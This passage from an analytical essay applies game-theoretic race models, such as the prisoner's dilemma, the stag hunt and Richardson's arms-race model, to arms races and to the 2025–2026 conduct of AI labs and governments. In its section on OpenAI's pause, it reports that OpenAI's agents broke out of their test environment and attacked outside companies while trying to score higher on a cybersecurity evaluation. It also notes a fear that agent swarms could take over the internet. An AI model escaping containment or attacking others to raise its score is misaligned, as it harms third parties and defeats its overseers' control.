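If both states have the same values, their weapons settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*) as long as the reaction *k* is smaller than the fatigue *a*. If *g* is 1 and *a* is 0.2, each state ends up with 5 units of weapons when it does not react to its rival, 10 when *k* is 0.1, and 50 when *k* is 0.18. If *k* is larger than *a*, both states keep arming without limit. Small errors in estimating *k* can therefore lead to very different predictions.

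Richardson found support for his model in the rapid growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. But Smith notes that spending could grow the same way if each country's arms industry pushed it up, or if both sides were responding to a third party. Later researchers tested directly for a reaction by checking whether one state's spending helps to predict its rival's.

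Studies of military spending have often failed to find an arms race between rival states. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as having been in an arms race and found that spending was independent in most of them. Smith concludes that there is little evidence of stable reactions of the kind Richardson described. The main exception was India and Pakistan, which Dunne and Smith (2007) discuss in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. Each country's spending responded to the other's from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

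*Arms Races* did find a reaction, but of a different form. It compared Richardson's model with one based on how people perceive changes in size, using data from seven races, and the second model fitted better. In that model, the follower reacts more and more strongly as the leader's weapons increase, while the leader's reaction follows a different curve. In the laboratory patent races, by contrast, players made less effort when they were further behind. However, the two states in an arms race may have built up weapons for unrelated reasons, and fitting curves to two growing series can't rule this out.

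Weak reactions count against Richardson's model, but they don't show that states race less than game theory predicts. Two states in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would each arm whatever the other did, so a statistician would find no reaction even though both were arming as much as game theory predicts. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a change in one side's behaviour should affect the other's. The weak results therefore count mainly against the idea that arms races are spirals of mutual fear, an idea that also underlies the self-fulfilling prophecy.

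If states don't respond to a rival's weapons, they may not respond to its restraint either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that there is virtually no evidence from the Cold War that other states reciprocated American restraint. The institute advocates modernising US nuclear weapons, but its claim fits the statistical results better than the belief that restraint reliably calms a rival.

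States may also be responding to each other in ways that such tests can't detect. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models two equal states that can each build one unit of weapons per period and then choose whether to attack. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender. Both states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, so each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1). If *m* is 1.5, each state stops at 3 units, because 4 against 3 is not enough to win. If *m* is 1.1, each needs 11 units.

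Once both states have stopped building up their weapons, their arsenals stay constant, so data from that period would show no reaction, even though each state stays armed only because of the other. Fearon's equilibrium also involves much less racing than a permanent arms race, unless attackers need almost no advantage to win. His analysis is purely theoretical and does not show that real states stop where the model predicts.

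The results of the statistical tests also depend on how researchers measure spending, which exchange rate they use and how many years they allow for a reaction. A test may therefore fail because the theory is wrong or only because one of these choices was. Military budgets usually resemble those of the year before, which leaves little variation for a rival's spending to explain. As in the laboratory contests, spending more does not necessarily mean giving up safety.

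### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s shows how far a state can misjudge its rival. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within three or four years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

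By September 1961, US intelligence had used spy satellite photographs to help cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower still. Kennedy had meanwhile accelerated the main US missile programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and hundreds of other missiles on submarines. In a speech that year, Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary since 1961, said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans.

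In this case, a false belief about a rival led to more weapons than accurate information would have justified. A model in which both sides know each other's forces would have predicted less arming than occurred. Khrushchev's boasts also had the same effect as a reputation for racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where even a rational firm keeps going if it thinks its rival will never stop.

McNamara's explanation is incomplete because much of the build-up continued after the missile gap turned out not to exist. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the strategist Desmond Ball argued that domestic politics and bargaining within the government explained much of the build-up. Race models that treat a state as a single player leave out these pressures.

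One case also can't show how common this kind of error is or which direction it usually takes. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974 that US forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had mostly been too low during the 1960s, after the overestimates of the missile gap.

### Whether political leaders play like everyone else

Most experiments on cooperation use students or members of the public, but experienced officials make the decisions in a race between states. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck, Emilie Hafner-Burton and others had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years of relevant experience, play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing.

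A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but students and members of the public often reject low ones. The leaders were even more likely to reject them, and those with more experience demanded more, so experience had not brought them closer to the selfish players in standard theory. Both sides lose when they fail to agree, so this departure from theory does not bring more cooperation. In a race between states, a government might likewise reject an agreement to slow down because it considered the terms unfair, even if racing would leave it worse off.

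In another experiment from 2014, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and others measured how patient 92 members of the US policy elite were and how well they anticipated other players' moves, then asked them about hypothetical trade agreements. Those who anticipated moves better were more willing to ratify an agreement, and this skill made twice as much difference as adding a way to enforce the agreement. Skilled strategists may thus see more value in cooperation. But trade agreements usually benefit both sides, so support for them is weak evidence about restraint in a race that only one side can win.

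The political scientist Joshua Kertzer doubts that leaders are so different from ordinary citizens. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), he combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. He also analysed 43 years of foreign policy surveys and concluded that much of the difference in opinion came from elites' demographic traits, such as education and sex, rather than their expertise.

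These findings conflict less than they seem to, because LeVeck and colleagues measured how often people reject offers, while Kertzer's experiments measured how people respond to a change. Leaders could arm more often than citizens would and still respond to a threat as citizens do. Experiments on ordinary people may therefore be a reasonable guide to how leaders respond to incentives, even if they predict poorly how often leaders race.

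Neither kind of study put leaders in a race, and most participants were legislators, officials or advisers, not heads of government. They also answered alone, whereas real leaders usually decide with others. In the centipede game, groups stopped cooperating earlier than individuals, so even experiments on experienced leaders may overstate how much restraint a government would show.

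## What AI labs and governments have done

Race models are meant to predict how AI labs and governments behave, so what labs and governments have done should be the most direct evidence on whether the models overstate racing. Interpreting that evidence requires first knowing what each kind of model predicts.

If racing is a dominant strategy, a lab never delays voluntarily, whatever its rivals do. In a stag hunt, a lab delays if it is confident enough that its rivals will too. A conditional cooperator copies its rivals, as many participants in the online AI race seem to have done. It slows down after a rival slows down and cuts safety after a rival cuts it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader slows down even while its rival races, if the shared risk is high enough.

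| Model | While rivals race | When rivals slow down | What the lab responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is dominant | Races | Races | Nothing that rivals do |
| Stag hunt | Races | Slows down | What it expects of rivals |
| Conditional cooperation | Races | Slows down | What rivals did last |
| High shared risk | Slows down if it leads | Slows down | The danger itself |

A lab in a stag hunt may slow down before any rival does if it expects its rivals to slow down too, whereas a conditional cooperator waits until it sees them do so. Conditional cooperation can also occur when each round is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the labs expect more rounds.

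### Shorter tests, escape clauses and talk of winning

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous capabilities, down from months for earlier models. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. If the shorter tests found as much as the longer ones, OpenAI gave up no safety, so the change was not racing in the sense used here.

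That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk if another developer was already creating it. The same reasoning applies in Tan's model when the shared catastrophe cancels out.

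These clauses are written evidence that the two labs were prepared to lower their standards to match a rival's. They fit a stag hunt or conditional cooperation better than a game in which racing is the dominant strategy, since a lab that always did best by racing would have no reason to wait for another lab to race first. Such a lab might still publish a policy like this to reassure customers or regulators.

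The US government has used the language of competition more openly. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*, which opens by describing a contest for global dominance. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a Treasury official ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This prediction about China would be unnecessary in a prisoner's dilemma, where the United States would race even if China paused. The remark leaves open what the government would do if it believed China was willing to stop.

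Officials have also been less consistent than the strategy suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the administration publicly championed deregulation to stay ahead of China, while officials privately considered a hands-off approach untenable. Fearing cyberattacks, they had already improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

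### What the heads of the labs say they would prefer

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and take it to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did the same.

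The answers are evidence against deadlock, in which each lab prefers mutual racing to mutual safety. They do not distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone but would then race anyway. It would be more revealing to ask whether a lab would stay paused if its rivals were certain to do so and could not respond to anything it did. Amodei's stress on enforcement hints that he expects somebody to be tempted to break a pause, though the difficulty may also be in verifying one.

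Employees gave a similar account in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their July statement asking the US government for help with tools to slow AI development. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The 1,386 signatories know the industry from the inside, but most don't decide when their employer trains a model, and signing didn't commit anyone to slowing down.

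### From OpenAI's pause to the White House Accord

The first large act of restraint in 2026 followed an accident at OpenAI. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of their test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

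OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, which contradicts a model in which no lab ever delays. But the incident had also shown OpenAI that its security was inadequate, and another breach could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A selfish lab may stop to repair a fault that mainly threatens itself, just as private risk made waiting attractive in the centipede game.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), at about the same time. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's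 could take over the entire internet.

The plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR lasting access to the company, similar to an employee's. The second is agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic acted alone on the step that lets outsiders observe it, while the limits on speed depended on other parties. This is sensible in a stag hunt, where a lab that can prove its restraint makes restraint safer for its rivals. It would also suit a lab that wanted credit for openness without slowing down much.

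Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators verify whether a lab keeps its safety commitments. They don't slow labs down, but they could make a later agreement to slow down easier to check.

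### Two announcements on 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

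Amodei called halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. A lab gives up nothing by proposing shared limits until somebody adopts binding ones. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI and that competition drives progress. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

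The clearest case of one lab matching another involved publishing information. In November OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures, which he described as "responding in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

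That looks like conditional cooperation, but public comparison may have played a part. Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who thanked OpenAI for disclosing more than Anthropic had. Publishing a chart did not slow either lab down. A limit based on pretraining loss would not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code, so a lab could respect the limit and still make its models more capable.

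### How much the restraint slows development

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But a delay in pretraining sets a company back less than a halt in development, because researchers keep working during the delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect if a lab keeps to it for every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later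 superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI research fully automated 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | AI research fully automated 2 months later; nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

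A 14-day wait can cause a 37-day delay because the lab waits again after each generation. Each wait adds less than 14 days because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model and would share its errors. Lifland stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions.

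In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic's waiting period provides about a tenth of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the policy to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour.

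A race model that predicts no voluntary delay is therefore only slightly wrong about Anthropic. If dangerous capabilities would otherwise arrive in a year, a three-day delay postpones them by less than 1 per cent of that time. But a lab can also race less by moving resources to safety. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, racing less means changing how a firm divides its resources in this way.

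Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, but Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all labs. If the proposal is sincere, the company would restrain itself much more when its rivals had to do the same. A lab in a stag hunt would behave like that, but so would a lab in a prisoner's dilemma that supported a law binding everyone.

### China

There is much less evidence of this kind about the Chinese labs. One of them, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Zhipu's signature shows only what it was willing to promise. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so Chinese labs are close enough to affect American decisions.

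Talks between the US and Chinese governments have not addressed the pace of AI development. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei mentions that in September 2026, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and regular contact may build trust, but using a hotline doesn't require either country to slow its AI development.

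American supporters of pacing also want to slow China. Amodei calls for cooperation on safety but also supports export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backs three other bills intended to restrain China. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, slowing a rival can make the leader safer, because a larger lead lets it take more precautions. But a Chinese official might see these measures as proof that the United States is racing.

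Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. He disagrees with Amodei largely about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough.

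### One record, several games

A single act of restraint is not strong evidence for one kind of race, because a lab could have reasons for restraint in several kinds. Suppose an observer initially considers a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally likely, and thinks a lab would have a 50 per cent chance of announcing a six-week delay in the stag hunt and a 30 per cent chance in the prisoner's dilemma, where it might want to please regulators. After the announcement, the probability of a stag hunt is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5 per cent. The announcement would prove that the race was a stag hunt only if a lab in a prisoner's dilemma never had a reason to delay.

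Labs have many reasons for restraint, and some are commercial. Anthropic used part of its delay to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets and which a rival could steal. Amodei also describes restraint as a way to recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If safety attracts staff and customers, a lab may gain from it whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz objects that by trying to lead this "race to the top", Anthropic also draws others into the race to superintelligence.

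Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that regulation would favour established companies, as critics of pacing have warned. One morning's share price isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

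The labs may also have given up less by pausing than it seemed. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when demand for its new model GPT-6 Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training less would have freed some computing power, although nothing in the reports suggests that this was why OpenAI paused.

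A lab may slow down to prevent stricter rules, and the government had already intervened against both companies in the summer. Conversely, labs may lack an agreement even if they don't prefer to race. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

The timing of the labs' statements also doesn't show whether they were responding to each other. Altman's talk of a joint pause, Amodei's first essay and the support from other executives all came within weeks. The labs could have been responding to each other or to the accident they had all seen, which Amodei urged every company to treat as if it had happened to them. Researchers who study drug companies and military spending have the same difficulty telling these two explanations apart.

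A race model may even predict restraint. RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American ones, and that China has fallen behind as a result. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the leader's highest sustainable safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, so the leader becomes more careful without becoming more cooperative.

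Beliefs can likewise make a cautious lab look like a reckless one. RogerDearnaley imagines a lab that thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the lab develops it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By the lab's own estimate, stopping alone would double the risk of a bad outcome, from 20 to 40 per cent. It would therefore keep up with its rivals for the sake of safety, and to an observer it would look the same as a lab that cared only about winning. Tan's "saviour premium" describes this incentive, and nobody outside the lab can check whether the belief is sincere.

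### Observations that could separate the explanations

The most useful test would be a case where the leader slowed down for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as a court order or a fire in a data centre. In a prisoner's dilemma, a close follower would then try to overtake. In a stag hunt, it would slow down too if it expected the leader to stay slow. A slowdown by the follower would be less informative, since in several models a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. Anthropic's delay lasts until at least January, so its rivals' training decisions until then are a small test of this kind. It is a poor test because Anthropic chose to delay and its rivals know the same facts about the danger.

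If Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait for several generations of models while its competitors use new models immediately, a private benefit or a high shared risk would be a more likely explanation than a stag hunt or conditional cooperation. If Anthropic drops the wait and cites its competitors as the reason, that would be evidence that it reduces its caution to match theirs.

A stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma produce similar conduct in public, but labs' secret behaviour could show which game they are in. A lab in a stag hunt has no reason to cheat on a rival it trusts to be safe, even if nobody would notice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, fear of retaliation deters the lab from cheating, so it would cheat if it could hide it for long enough. Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers might discover such cheating, but evaluators also make it less likely, so a lab's good behaviour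 while they are present is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

How labs behave at the end of the race would be revealing for a similar reason, though the evidence would come too late to be of much use. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post doesn't expect Amodei to fake a pause until perhaps the last few months before superintelligence, because doing so earlier would waste Anthropic's reputation for a small gain. If labs hold back only to protect their reputations, they should stop doing so at that point, as players did in the last rounds of the laboratory games. In a stag hunt, they would have no such reason to defect.

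Regular measurements could be available sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and said it would expect them to change if labs coordinated the pace of development. Comparable figures from every lab, before and after an agreement, would show whether labs slow down when they have good reason to expect the others to do the same.

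To find out whether a model overstates racing, researchers would also need to know the labs' incentives. Evaluators with access to a lab could ask its leaders in confidence what they expect to gain by coming first, what they would still have in second place, how likely they think a disaster is and what they expect their rivals to do. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists similar questions and found that the biologists greatly overestimated how much losing a race would hurt them. With answers from AI labs, a modeller could calculate how much racing to expect in equilibrium and compare it with how much the labs actually race.
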